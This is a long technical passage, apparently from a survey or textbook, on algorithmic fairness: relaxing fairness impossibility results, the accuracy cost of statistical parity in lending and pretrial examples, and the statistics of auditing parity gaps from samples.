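Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, include parity as well as separation and sufficiency. Their method sorts an existing model's scores into bins and randomly moves some members of each group to other bins. It uses an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, to look for the smallest total movement that keeps violations of all three criteria within chosen margins.

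They first ran it with 50 bins and a margin of 3 points for each criterion on six ACS prediction tasks, a heart disease dataset and COMPAS. In a second set of experiments, they tried to halve each violation on the ACS tasks. All three violations fell on new data, and the AUC dropped by less than 0.001 in every task, but the violations often fell by less than half. In predicting income, for example, the parity violation fell from 0.017 to 0.013, and the largest difference between groups in the share of positive outcomes within a bin fell from 0.20 to 0.15.

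These margins are much looser than they look, because they apply to each bin separately. With 50 bins, an average bin holds only 2% of a group. Suppose 3% of A and 1% of B fall in each of the top 25 bins, and the reverse in each of the bottom 25. The gap in every bin is 2 points, so parity holds within the 3-point margin. But a lender that accepts the top half of the bins accepts 75% of A and 25% of B.

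Jiang and Dobriban tested the method on yes-or-no decisions in the COMPAS data, aiming for gaps of at most 5 points. It left a parity gap of 26 points, barely below the unconstrained model's 28, and accuracy fell from 68% to 63%. They attribute this to the method setting each group's threshold at that group's median score, which excludes many useful rules.

Their own method first works out which true and false positive rates the model can reach in each group, then picks the most accurate combination within the tolerances. It reaches that combination by setting thresholds for each group and changing a few decisions at random. With gaps of at most 5 points allowed in acceptance rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and positive predictive values, it randomly changed about 6% of decisions for COMPAS and 3% for a task of predicting income from ACS data with five groups.

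| | COMPAS, before | COMPAS, after | ACS income, before | ACS income, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 61% | 79% | 69% |
| Parity gap | 28 points | 5 points | 25 points | 5 points |
| True positive rate gap | 27 points | 3 points | 24 points | 5 points |
| False positive rate gap | 19 points | 5 points | 9 points | 3 points |
| Positive predictive value gap | 7 points | 7 points | 23 points | 7 points |
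| Negative predictive value gap | 3 points | 15 points | 8 points | 23 points |

The four targeted gaps were at or near 5 points, but the gap in negative predictive values, which the method did not constrain, grew sharply in both datasets. The bound on ε + σ predicts this. If groups with different base rates have similar acceptance rates and similar positive predictive values, the difference in base rates has to appear among the people the rule rejects.

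Much of the loss in accuracy was unavoidable with these models. Even a version that used the test data to choose the best rates reached only 62% on COMPAS and 69% on the income task. When Jiang and Dobriban added negative predictive values to the targets, they often found no solution within a tolerance of 5 points. They widened the tolerance to 10 points and dropped the constraints on acceptance rates and false positive rates. Accuracy on the income task then fell from 78% to about 57%, and the parity gap doubled from 24 to 48 points.

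A tolerance of 5 points makes parity and separation compatible in many realistic cases. It does little to reconcile parity with full sufficiency unless base rates are already close.

### Requiring parity only along some causal paths

Another way to soften the conflict is to ask where a difference between groups comes from. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) splits the parity gap into three parts: a direct effect of group membership on the prediction, an indirect effect through factors it influences, such as education, and a "spurious" part due to characteristics that are only correlated with group membership, such as age.

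Someone then has to decide which of these paths may affect decisions. Plečko and Bareinboim borrow the legal idea of business necessity, under which an employer may use a criterion that disadvantages a group if the job requires it. They require the group's effect on the prediction to equal its effect on the real outcome along paths that are business necessities, and to be zero along all other paths.

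Suppose that 15 points of the 20-point gap in repayment between A and B arise because belonging to B lowers people's income, and the other 5 because applicants from B happen to be younger. If a court accepts age but not income as a reason for different treatment, the two groups' average scores should differ by 5 points. If it accepts neither, the averages should be equal, as parity requires. If it accepts both, they should differ by the full 20 points, as they do for a calibrated score. Unlike conditional statistical parity, this rule also limits how much an accepted characteristic may count, so the lender could not exaggerate the importance of age to produce a 10-point difference.

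Plečko and Bareinboim imagined a court that lets predictions of reoffending differ between white and non-white defendants because of age and sex, but not directly because of race or through criminal record. They compared COMPAS with a predictor they built to remove the forbidden effects. The table gives the size of each effect in percentage points.

| Path | Actual reoffending | COMPAS | Adjusted predictor |
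|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| Through prior offences, juvenile offences and the charge | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Through age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

COMPAS fails the court's test on the first two paths. The adjusted predictor passes because its effects along those paths are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its effect along the third is statistically indistinguishable from the effect on actual reoffending. It is closer to parity than COMPAS but less well calibrated. When Plečko and Bareinboim varied the set of accepted paths, accepting none gave the smallest parity gap and the largest violation of sufficiency. Accepting both the age-and-sex path and the criminal-record path gave the largest gap and the smallest violation. The theorem still holds, and a rule between these extremes satisfies neither criterion exactly, but the choice of accepted paths now gives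 a reason for the size of each violation.

The method needs strong assumptions:

- The analyst must know which characteristics group membership influences and which merely accompany it.
- No unrecorded factor may affect both, say, a defendant's criminal record and the chance of reoffending. Weaker assumptions give only a range for each effect.
- The recorded outcomes must be right. If arrest records are biased, the method preserves that bias along every accepted path.
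- A court, regulator or company must choose the accepted paths, which is a moral and legal question that the data cannot answer.

Passing the test is also a weaker condition than sufficiency, even if every path is accepted, because the test compares only averages. A lender could pass by basing its scores on something irrelevant to repayment that happens to differ between the groups by the right amount.

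*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) takes the causal approach further. It proposes adjusting the data, before training a model, towards an imagined world in which the protected attribute does not affect the outcome. Base rates are equal in that world, so parity, separation and sufficiency no longer conflict. But the criteria then hold for the imagined outcomes rather than the real ones. If the adjusted records show 500 people in B who would repay when only 300 really would, the lender can satisfy all three criteria in its adjusted data while its borrowers in B default far more often than those in A.

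## What does statistical parity cost in accuracy?

When base rates differ, a rule that satisfies statistical parity must make some mistakes, even if its predictions are perfect. In the loan example, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. Most real models already make more mistakes than that, so this bound does not show how much accuracy they would lose by adopting parity. The loss depends largely on how many people are close to the threshold. In several published experiments, accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less, but in a well-known study of credit scores, parity reduced the lender's profit by 30%.

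### A lower bound on errors

A group's error rate, e, is the share of its members whose decision does not match their outcome. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under statistical parity, e_A + e_B is at least the difference in base rates between groups A and B.

1. A group's acceptance rate q differs from its base rate p by the share of wrong acceptances minus the share of wrong refusals, so e ≥ |q − p|.
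2. Under parity q is the same in both groups, so e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − q| + |q − p_B|.
3. The right-hand side is at least |p_A − p_B|, because going from p_A to p_B by way of q cannot be shorter than going directly.

A lender that could foresee every outcome would reach this limit. If it accepts 50% of each group, it makes no errors in A, but in B it accepts the 300 people who would repay and 200 who would default, an error rate of 20%. If it accepts 30% of each group instead, it makes no errors in B but refuses 200 applicants in A who would repay. Any acceptance rate between 30% and 50% also produces 200 errors in total, divided between the two groups.

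The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. If B made up 10% of applicants, the same lender, accepting 50% of each group, would misclassify 2% of all applicants but still 20% of B. Overall accuracy can therefore be high even when a small group has a high error rate.

Allowing a parity gap of ε lowers the bound to |p_A − p_B| − ε. If the lender allows a gap of 5 points, its two error rates must add up to at least 15 points.

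These results put a lower bound on total error, not on the error that parity adds. The lender in the example has an error rate of 20% in each group, so the sum is already 40 points, twice the bound. The sum also exceeds the bound in the Adult census data, where Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31% for men and 11% for women, so the bound is about 20 points, but the unconstrained network's error rates added up to 27.5 points.

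Statistical parity can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal. In Hedden's coin example, both rooms had the same base rate, but the best predictor called heads for 60% of the coins in one room and 50% in the other. To reach parity, it would have to call heads for two more coins, each with only a 40% chance of landing heads, which raises the expected number of errors among the 40 coins from 12 to 12.4.

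### A separate threshold for each group

Suppose the lender has decided what share of each group to accept. The most accurate way to do it is to take the applicants most likely to repay in each group, which means setting a threshold for A and another for B. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, used this argument to prove that the best rule under parity has one constant threshold per group. (If many applicants have the same score, the lender may have to choose among them at random.)

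The thresholds have a simple form. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule accepts everyone who is more likely than not to repay, so its threshold is ½. To reduce a gap that favours A, the best rule uses

- ½ + λ/(2π_A) for group A
- ½ − λ/(2π_B) for group B,

where π is the group's share of the population and λ is just large enough to bring the gap within the tolerance. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) derives thresholds of this kind, and *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) confirms that no change is needed if the unconstrained rule is already within the tolerance.

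The threshold shifts more in the smaller group because each changed decision there has a larger effect on the group's acceptance rate. If B made up 10% of applicants, its threshold would move nine times as far as A's. A lender that wants parity for a small minority while losing as little accuracy as possible will therefore lower the minority's threshold much more than it raises everyone else's.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, showed that the loss in accuracy is a convex function of the reduction in the parity gap, so each further point of reduction lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. This does not hold in general for the parity ratio.

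### Reaching parity before, during or after training

Some methods change the data before training. One replaces each person's score or feature with their percentile within their own group, as race-norming did with test scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that converting the risk scores this way gives the best rule under parity, but converting the individual features does not always do so. Another method changes some negative outcomes in the protected group's training data to positive ones.

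Methods applied during training penalize violations of parity. Zhao and Gordon used an adversary, a second network that learns to predict a person's sex from the main network's internal features. The main network learns to predict income while making sex harder to predict from those features, and a weight sets the importance of the second objective.

| Weight on the adversary | Error rate | Parity gap |
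|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

Cutting the gap from 19 points to 3 added less than one point of error. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points of error but hardly changed the gap, so this second increase is probably due to a failure of the training method rather than to parity itself.

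Penalties are awkward to tune because developers usually have to retrain the model to try a different balance between fairness and accuracy. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) aims to avoid this with a model whose balance developers can change after training, using no more computation than one ordinary prediction. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) builds the threshold shifts into training by weighting different people's errors differently, and covers several protected attributes at once.

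Methods that work after training leave the model alone and change its decisions. They suit a lender that buys its scores from another company, but the lender must know each applicant's group when it decides. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML’s impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, give a simple algorithm of this type. They wrote it for the parity ratio, but it works the same way for the gap:

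1. Accept everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%.
2. For each accepted person in A and each refused person in B, work out how many errors one would expect to add by reversing the decision. If the chance of repaying is s, this is 2s − 1 for a refusal in A and 1 − 2s for an acceptance in B.
3. Reverse the decisions that close the most of the gap per added error, and stop when the gap is within the tolerance.

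Suppose the lender uses a detailed score and, as before, accepts 500 people in A and 380 in B, with the same number of errors. The table lists everyone whose decision the lender could reverse to reduce the gap.

| Applicants | Chance of repaying | Reversed decision | Added errors per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in A | 55% | Refuse | 0.10 |
| 100 in B | 40% | Accept | 0.20 |
| 100 in A | 75% | Refuse | 0.50 |
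| 300 in A | 90% | Refuse | 0.80 |
| 520 in B | 4% | Accept | 0.92 |

The groups are the same size, so every reversal narrows the gap by 0.1 points, and the lender can start with the reversals that add the fewest errors. Refusing the 100 people in A with a 55% chance of repaying cuts the gap from 12 points to 2 and adds 10 errors. Accepting 20 of the people in B with a 40% chance of repaying closes the remaining 2 points and adds 4 more errors. The lender now accepts 40% of each group, and its accuracy has fallen from 80% to 79.3%. This result matches the formula with λ = 0.1, which gives thresholds of 60% in A and 40% in B.

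Parity lowers accuracy far more if the lender knows only whether applicants have a clean payment record. Everyone it accepts in A then has an 80% chance of repaying, and everyone it refuses in B has a chance of about 10%, so nobody is close to the threshold. The lender loses the least accuracy by refusing 120 people in A, which adds 72 errors and lowers accuracy to 76.4%. This reaches parity without giving anyone in B a loan, which may not be what supporters of parity intend.

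Better prediction does not always reduce the accuracy lost to parity, however. A lender that predicted every outcome correctly would make no errors without parity and 200 with it. That is still half as many errors as the lender in the example makes without parity, so accuracy can remain high even when parity reduces it substantially.

### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy gives equal weight to lending to someone who defaults and rejecting someone who would have repaid, but a lender does not. Hardt and colleagues estimated how much profit parity costs a lender, using a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The Federal Reserve data described earlier contain 174,047 records with both a score and an outcome, about three-quarters of them for white people.

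The scores run from 300 to 850. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders often require a score of 620 for their best rates, and 82% of people with that score did not default. Hardt and colleagues took this as the break-even point, which means a default costs about 4.6 times as much as a good loan earns. They found the most profitable thresholds under each of four rules and compared the profits with those of a lender free to choose any threshold for each group.

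| Lending rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Separation | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Parity costs about 30% of the profit, more than four times as much as equal opportunity. Among people who would repay, black people find it much harder to get a loan than white or Asian people when the lender uses one threshold, but easier under parity. Separation is expensive because the scores predict default better for white people than for the other groups, and a lender that has to equalise both error rates cannot take advantage of this.

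These percentages are not estimates of a real bank's losses. Falling behind on any account is much more common than defaulting on a particular new loan, and the risk of such a default at the break-even score is only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it shows the differences between the criteria more clearly. They also took the scores as given, whereas a lender that retrained its model with parity in mind might lose less.

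In pretrial detention, the accuracy lost to statistical parity harms other people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County to compare rules that detain 30% of defendants. The rule that prevents the most violent crime applies a single risk threshold to everyone, and it detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Under statistical parity, 17% of the people detained are defendants whom that rule would release, and an equal number of riskier defendants go free. They estimated that violent crime by released defendants would rise by 9% under statistical parity, and by 4% if parity were required only among defendants with a similar number of previous convictions.

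### Rules that may not use the group

Many methods use group membership during training but produce a rule that does not take it as an input, often because the law may forbid separate thresholds. Menon and Williamson derived the best rule of this kind. It raises or lowers each person's threshold according to the probability, given their other features, that they belong to a particular group. The rule therefore treats people differently for resembling a group, whether or not they belong to it.

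Lipton and colleagues simulated hiring data in which employers hired on work experience alone. Women had about 5 years of experience on average and men had 11. Women also tended to have longer hair, which was irrelevant to the job. A model trained without constraints was 96% accurate, but it hired women at only 26% of the rate for men. An existing group-blind method raised this figure to 105%, but accuracy fell to 74% because the method had learned to favour long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted less experienced men with long hair.

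Group thresholds never change the order of people within a group. Lipton and colleagues proved that a group-blind rule cannot be more accurate than group thresholds with the same acceptance rates, because the thresholds already pick the people in each group who are most likely to have a positive outcome. The group-blind rule is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions. If the other features reveal the group completely, a flexible group-blind rule can reproduce the group thresholds exactly. It then treats the groups as differently as the thresholds do while appearing not to, and developers have a reason to add features that predict only the group.

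The theorem assumes that the lender knows everyone's true chances, which no lender does, so Lipton and colleagues also compared the two approaches on five public datasets. In the table, the parity ratio is the protected group's acceptance rate divided by the other group's, so it can exceed 100%. The last column gives the parity ratio that group thresholds reached when they matched the group-blind method's accuracy.

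| Prediction | Accuracy, no constraint | Accuracy, group-blind | Ratio, no constraint | Ratio, group-blind | Ratio, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 85% | 85% | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to marketing | 89% | 89% | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 82% | 74% | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaving | 87% | 86% | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaving | 80% | 79% | 49% | 84% | 100% |

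Group thresholds reached parity with an accuracy loss of about one point or less on three of the datasets. The group-blind method increased the disparity on two of them, including the credit data, where it also lost eight points of accuracy. Some of its failures are due to the approximation it uses rather than to group-blindness.

### Accuracy measured against biased records

All of these losses in accuracy are measured against recorded outcomes, which may be wrong more often for one group than another. Hardt and colleagues warn that the outcome variable may be biased. If it is, some decisions counted as errors are correct.

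Zhao and Gordon's bound shows how large the effect can be. In the earlier case, 500 people in B would repay, as in A, but the records count 200 of them as defaulters. A lender that accepts exactly the people who would repay satisfies parity and makes no mistakes. According to the records, it makes 200 mistakes in B, and these seem unavoidable because the bound calculated from the records is 20 points. The bound calculated from true outcomes is zero. In general, if a share ℓ of a group's records are wrong, the measured error rate can differ from the true one by up to ℓ in either direction.

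Parity can still reduce accuracy after the records are corrected. The lender that looks only at payment records can close its 12-point gap in two ways, and the table gives the expected number of added errors for each.

| Way of reaching parity | Added errors, by the records | Added errors, in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse 120 people in A with a clean record | 72 | 72 |
| Accept 120 people in B without one | 97 | 35 |

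Judged by the records, accepting more people from B appears to add almost three times as many errors as it really does. A lender relying on the records would choose the wrong policy, because refusing people in A appears to add fewer errors but really adds about twice as many. Achieving parity by accepting more people from B still adds 35 errors, because only about 36% of the people in B without a clean record would repay and the lender cannot tell which ones. Parity improves true accuracy only if the extra people accepted are more likely than not to repay, or if the people newly refused are more likely than not to default.

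Lipton and colleagues introduced a known bias into data on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men's and women's admission rates were originally within 1% of each other, and the researchers changed 25% of the women's admissions to rejections. A model trained on the altered data admitted women at 71% of the rate for men. Group thresholds raised this ratio to about 100%, roughly restoring the original balance, and accuracy was less than one percentage point lower than with the group-blind method. The group-blind method could raise the ratio only to 78%, and it turned 43 admissions into rejections, five of them for women whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

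### Recent estimates

Recent experiments mostly report small losses. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) compared models with and without fairness constraints on five datasets and found that accuracy differed by at most 6 percentage points. It was identical on two medical datasets and slightly lower with the constraints on Adult, COMPAS and a set of student results. The existing method that Jiang and Dobriban tested on COMPAS, described earlier, lost only one point. Parity is harder to achieve when a model has to stay close to its best accuracy. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports that many training penalties keep the parity gap small at low accuracy, but that the gap widens quickly as accuracy rises.

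Figures like these combine the loss of accuracy that parity makes unavoidable with any further loss from the method used to reach it. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) separate the two by estimating the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve at each parity gap. The estimate requires only each person's group and estimated chance of a positive outcome. For a given λ, these determine the two thresholds, which determine the error rate and the gap, so varying λ gives the whole curve. On Adult, the estimated limit was below the error rates of all the methods they compared, even though the chances came from an imperfect model. A developer can use such a curve to check whether a loss of accuracy comes from parity itself or from a poor method, but the curve will be biased if the outcomes used to estimate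 it are biased.

Some researchers doubt that fairness and accuracy conflict in practice. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied 26 million property sales across the United States. Tax assessments there tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones. When they added property features to simulated assessment models, gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. They also cite earlier work that improved both by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in existing data.

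Fairness in that study meant that owners of cheap homes should not pay a higher share of their home's value in tax. A perfectly accurate assessment achieves this automatically, whereas perfect accuracy does not guarantee parity. But with parity too, a model well short of the best achievable curve can improve in both accuracy and fairness. The lender that knows only payment records could buy better data and reach parity with 414 errors, compared with 472 at parity without the new data.

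## How is statistical parity estimated from a labelled sample?

An auditor can estimate the parity gap by taking a random sample of people, calculating the acceptance rate in each group, and subtracting one rate from the other. The estimate depends on who happens to be in the sample. If the lender has many thousands of applicants and, as before, a true gap of 12 points, about 95% of audits with 1,000 people per group would come within 4.3 points of the true gap.

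### Which labels the sample needs

A parity audit needs only each person's group and decision. Measuring separation or sufficiency also requires each person's outcome, which a lender does not have for applicants it refused.

Even when everyone's outcome is known, parity is easier to measure than separation. Only people who would repay count towards the true positive rate, so the same sample gives a less precise estimate of it. In the loan example, an auditor would need about 1.8 times as many people to estimate the difference in true positive rates as precisely as the parity gap. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, found a similar factor of 1.6 for a model that predicts income.

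*Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) measured gender gaps in predictions of who is a surgeon or a physician, using samples of 10,000 to 120,000 people. With the smallest sample, the model predicted only 41 surgeons in the test set, and in some small samples the gap in true positive rates changed sign. The gap in acceptance rates, which measures statistical parity, was steadier, and the paper recommends it for small samples. But an auditor mainly concerned with equal opportunity should not switch to statistical parity just because it is easier to measure.

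In machine learning, "label" usually means the outcome that a model learns to predict, but a parity audit needs the model's own decisions. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), for example, gives its auditor a sample labelled by the audited model. An auditor who used the outcomes instead would measure the difference in base rates. For the lender, that would give a ratio of 30% to 50%, or 0.60, when the parity ratio of its decisions is 0.76.

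The two ratios can differ in either direction. The lender's decisions are closer to parity than its applicants' outcomes, but Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) found the opposite for the Adult census data in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*. In the data, the share of women with a high income was 0.36 times the share of men, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.38. All four models they trained were further from parity, with lower ratios in their predictions.

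Seeing inside the model also adds little to an estimate made from its decisions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and then trained neural networks to estimate each classifier's parity gap from a set of queries. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the estimating network was reasonably large. Access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs.

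### Count, divide, subtract

The estimate takes three steps.

1. Count the people in the sample from each group, n_A and n_B, and the number of them that the rule accepted, k_A and k_B.
2. Divide to get the acceptance rates, q_A = k_A/n_A and q_B = k_B/n_B.
3. Subtract to get the estimated gap, q_A − q_B.

If the sample contains 1,000 people from each group, and the lender accepted 500 from one and 380 from the other, the estimated gap is 0.50 − 0.38 = 0.12.

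The standard error measures how much this estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. A single yes-or-no decision has a variance of q(1 − q), which is largest when q is 50%. Averaging over n people divides the variance by n, and the variances of the two groups add up because the samples are independent:

standard error = √( q_A(1 − q_A)/n_A + q_B(1 − q_B)/n_B ).

The standard error here is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.2356/1,000) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. In large samples the estimate approximately follows a normal distribution, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 7.7 to 16.3 points. If many auditors each took their own sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

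With 100 people per group and the same acceptance rates, the standard error is 7.0 points and the interval runs from −1.7 to 25.7. The true gap could be more than twice the estimate, or it could slightly favour B.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues for reporting an interval for each group instead of one for the difference, so that experts see as much information as possible. Readers may then wrongly conclude that there is no evidence of a gap whenever the two intervals overlap. With 200 people per group, the interval is 43% to 57% for A and 31% to 45% for B. These overlap, but the interval for the gap is 2.3 to 21.7 percentage points, which excludes zero. It is best to report all three intervals.

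The formula measures uncertainty about who is in the sample, so it works for a lender that always gives the same applicant the same answer. The source of uncertainty matters more for conditional statistical parity, which auditors often test by regressing decisions or prices on group membership and a set of legitimate factors. The usual regression standard errors assume random noise in the prices. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) show that these standard errors are generally wrong for a fixed pricing algorithm, and derive correct ones. They tested car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois companies for the same standard driver in 923 ZIP codes. The corrected standard errors differed from the usual ones by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction. After accounting for risk and for location in Chicago, every company charged more in ZIP codes where most residents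 were not white, by $34 to $158 a year.

### An interval for the ratio

The estimated parity ratio is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. Its sampling distribution is lopsided in small samples, so statisticians usually calculate the interval for its logarithm and then convert back. The standard error of the logarithm is

√( (1 − q_A)/k_A + (1 − q_B)/k_B ) = √(0.5/500 + 0.62/380) = 0.051.

The logarithm of the ratio 0.76 is −0.274, and its interval runs from −0.375 to −0.174. Exponentiating the endpoints gives an interval for the ratio of 0.69 to 0.84. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives an interval for the ratio without taking logarithms, and the result is nearly the same for samples of this size.

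The sample ratio of 0.76 is below 0.8, but the population's ratio may not be. If the true rates were 50% and 40%, a ratio of 0.8, about 15% of samples this size would have a ratio of 0.76 or lower. The auditor would need about 3,850 people per group for a sample ratio of 0.76 to rule out a true ratio of 0.8.

Ratios are especially uncertain when acceptance is rare, because the standard error depends on the number of people accepted. If an employer hires 20 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 10 of 1,000 from the other, the ratio is 0.50, but the interval runs from 0.24 to 1.06. Even with 2,000 applicants, the auditor can't tell whether the second group's hiring rate is a quarter of the first group's or slightly higher than the first group's.

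### Very small groups

The normal approximation is unreliable when a group has very few acceptances or refusals. If a lender refuses all 10 people sampled from a group, the group's estimated acceptance rate and its contribution to the standard error are both 0, even though a sample of 10 is too small to establish that the true rate is 0.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use the normal formula only when the sample contains at least 30 accepted and 30 refused people in the group, and at least as many of each outside it. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts by treating every acceptance rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates this with the observed counts. It then simulates many pairs of acceptance rates and takes the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. For the group with 10 refusals and no acceptances, the method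 gives an acceptance rate between 0.2% and 28%, which is much more reasonable than an estimate of exactly zero.

A very small group provides little evidence about parity, whichever method is used. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how many refusals are needed to show that a group is at a disadvantage. If a rule refuses half of the population, a group of 10 needs at least 9 refusals. If the rule refuses 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, because a group of 35 with the same acceptance rate as everyone else would still be refused entirely about 2.5% of the time.

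They also split the COMPAS data into training and test sets in 20 different ways and checked whether each group's estimated gap exceeded the 10-point limit. One small group's gap exceeded it in about half of the splits. For that group, an auditor who compared the estimate with the limit and ignored the interval would have reached a verdict that depended on the split.

### How many people the auditor needs

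Suppose the auditor wants to be 95% sure that the estimate is within 5 points of the true gap. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is enough for any model, whatever its acceptance rates. For a random sample of n people from one group, the probability that the observed acceptance rate is off by t or more is at most 2exp(−2nt²). With n people from each group, a margin of ε and a permitted chance of failure of δ:

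1. The estimated gap can be off by ε or more only if at least one of the two acceptance rates is off by ε/2 or more.
2. For each group, the probability of this is at most 2exp(−nε²/2).
3. The probability that it happens in at least one group is therefore at most 4exp(−nε²/2).
4. Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = (2/ε²) ln(4/δ).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 800 × ln 80, or 3,506 people per group. The normal approximation gives about 770 per group even in the worst case, when both acceptance rates are 50%. Some of the difference arises because step 1 ignores that errors in the two rates can cancel out. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the gap requires only 1,476 people per group. With 3,506 people per group, however, both estimated acceptance rates are also within 2.5 points of their true values with at least 95% probability.

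In all of these formulas, halving the margin of error quadruples the required sample size. Estimating the gap to within 1 percentage point requires about 19,200 people per group by the normal approximation and about 87,600 by the formula above.

These numbers are per group because the smaller group limits the precision. If the auditor has data on a million people in A but only 100 in B, the uncertainty about B alone gives a margin of 9.5 points either way. If B makes up 5% of applicants, a simple random sample needs about 70,000 people to include 3,506 from B. If the auditor samples each group separately, 7,012 people are enough. Ajarra and Basu also state their requirements per group, so that the requirements hold whatever the groups' shares of the population.

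Sampling by group is possible only if the auditor knows people's groups in advance. It also makes the overall acceptance rate in the sample misleading, since B would make up half of the sample but only 5% of the applicants. The parity gap is unaffected because it compares the acceptance rates within each group.

Sampling equal numbers from each group is usually close to ideal for the lender. Singh and colleagues explain that the most precise estimate comes from sampling each group in proportion to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the group's acceptance rate. If a rule accepts 50% of one group and 5% of another, about 70% of the sample should come from the first group, because its acceptance rate is harder to estimate precisely.

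Often the auditor only wants to know whether the gap exceeds some tolerance. The sample size needed depends on how far the true gap is from that tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the auditor declares a violation if the estimate exceeds it by more than 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the lender's 12-point gap, the auditor needs about 780 people per group. If the true rates were 50% and 43%, a 7-point gap, the auditor would need about 9,700 per group. All these numbers hold only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and does not stop as soon as the result looks convincing.

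### Why the absolute gap is biased upward

Many audits report the size of the gap without its sign. This makes sense if either group might be at a disadvantage, but it biases the estimate upward. Suppose the lender accepts exactly 50% of both groups. A will be ahead in some samples and B in others, so the signed gaps average zero, but their absolute values are almost all positive. With 100 people per group, the absolute gap averages about 5.6 points even though there is no true gap. With 1,000 per group it averages 1.8 points, and with 10,000 about 0.6.

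Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that sample estimates of several common measures of disparity are biased upward. One such measure is the average distance of the groups' rates from their mean, which for two groups is half the absolute gap. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least the absolute value of the average.

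The bias is large only when the true gap is small compared with the standard error. For the lender's gap of 12 points, the bias is about 0.2 points with 100 people per group, because B comes out ahead in few samples. The bias does the most harm when gaps are compared. If an auditor finds a gap of 6 points between two small ethnic groups and 2 points between men and women, the true gap between the ethnic groups may be no larger than the one between men and women.

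The squared gap is easier to correct for bias than the absolute gap. On average, the squared estimate exceeds the true squared gap by the squared standard error, so one can subtract an estimate of that amount. Lum and colleagues use the same correction for the variance of rates across many groups. For two groups, it is simpler to choose the order of subtraction in advance and report the signed gap, which does not have this bias.

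They also warn that the bootstrap, a popular way of calculating an interval without a formula, can overstate the variance across groups. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the original sample, recalculates the measure each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Noise in the original sample already inflates the variance, and resampling adds more noise, which inflates it again. In simulations with 100 groups that all had the same true rate, none of 1,000 ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero. After a correction for both sources of noise, more than 99% of the intervals did.

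### Testing for zero gap or against a tolerance

A conventional significance test rejects the hypothesis that the true gap is zero if the 95% interval excludes zero. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) bases a certification procedure on this kind of test. The procedure issues a "certificate of fairness" if the test does not reject the hypothesis of no disparity.

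I think this is a serious mistake. A non-significant result may mean that the gap is small, or that the sample is too small to detect it. With 100 people per group, a test of this kind would miss the lender's 12-point gap about 60% of the time, and with 20 per group, almost 90% of the time. A company could therefore improve its chances of getting a certificate by providing less data.

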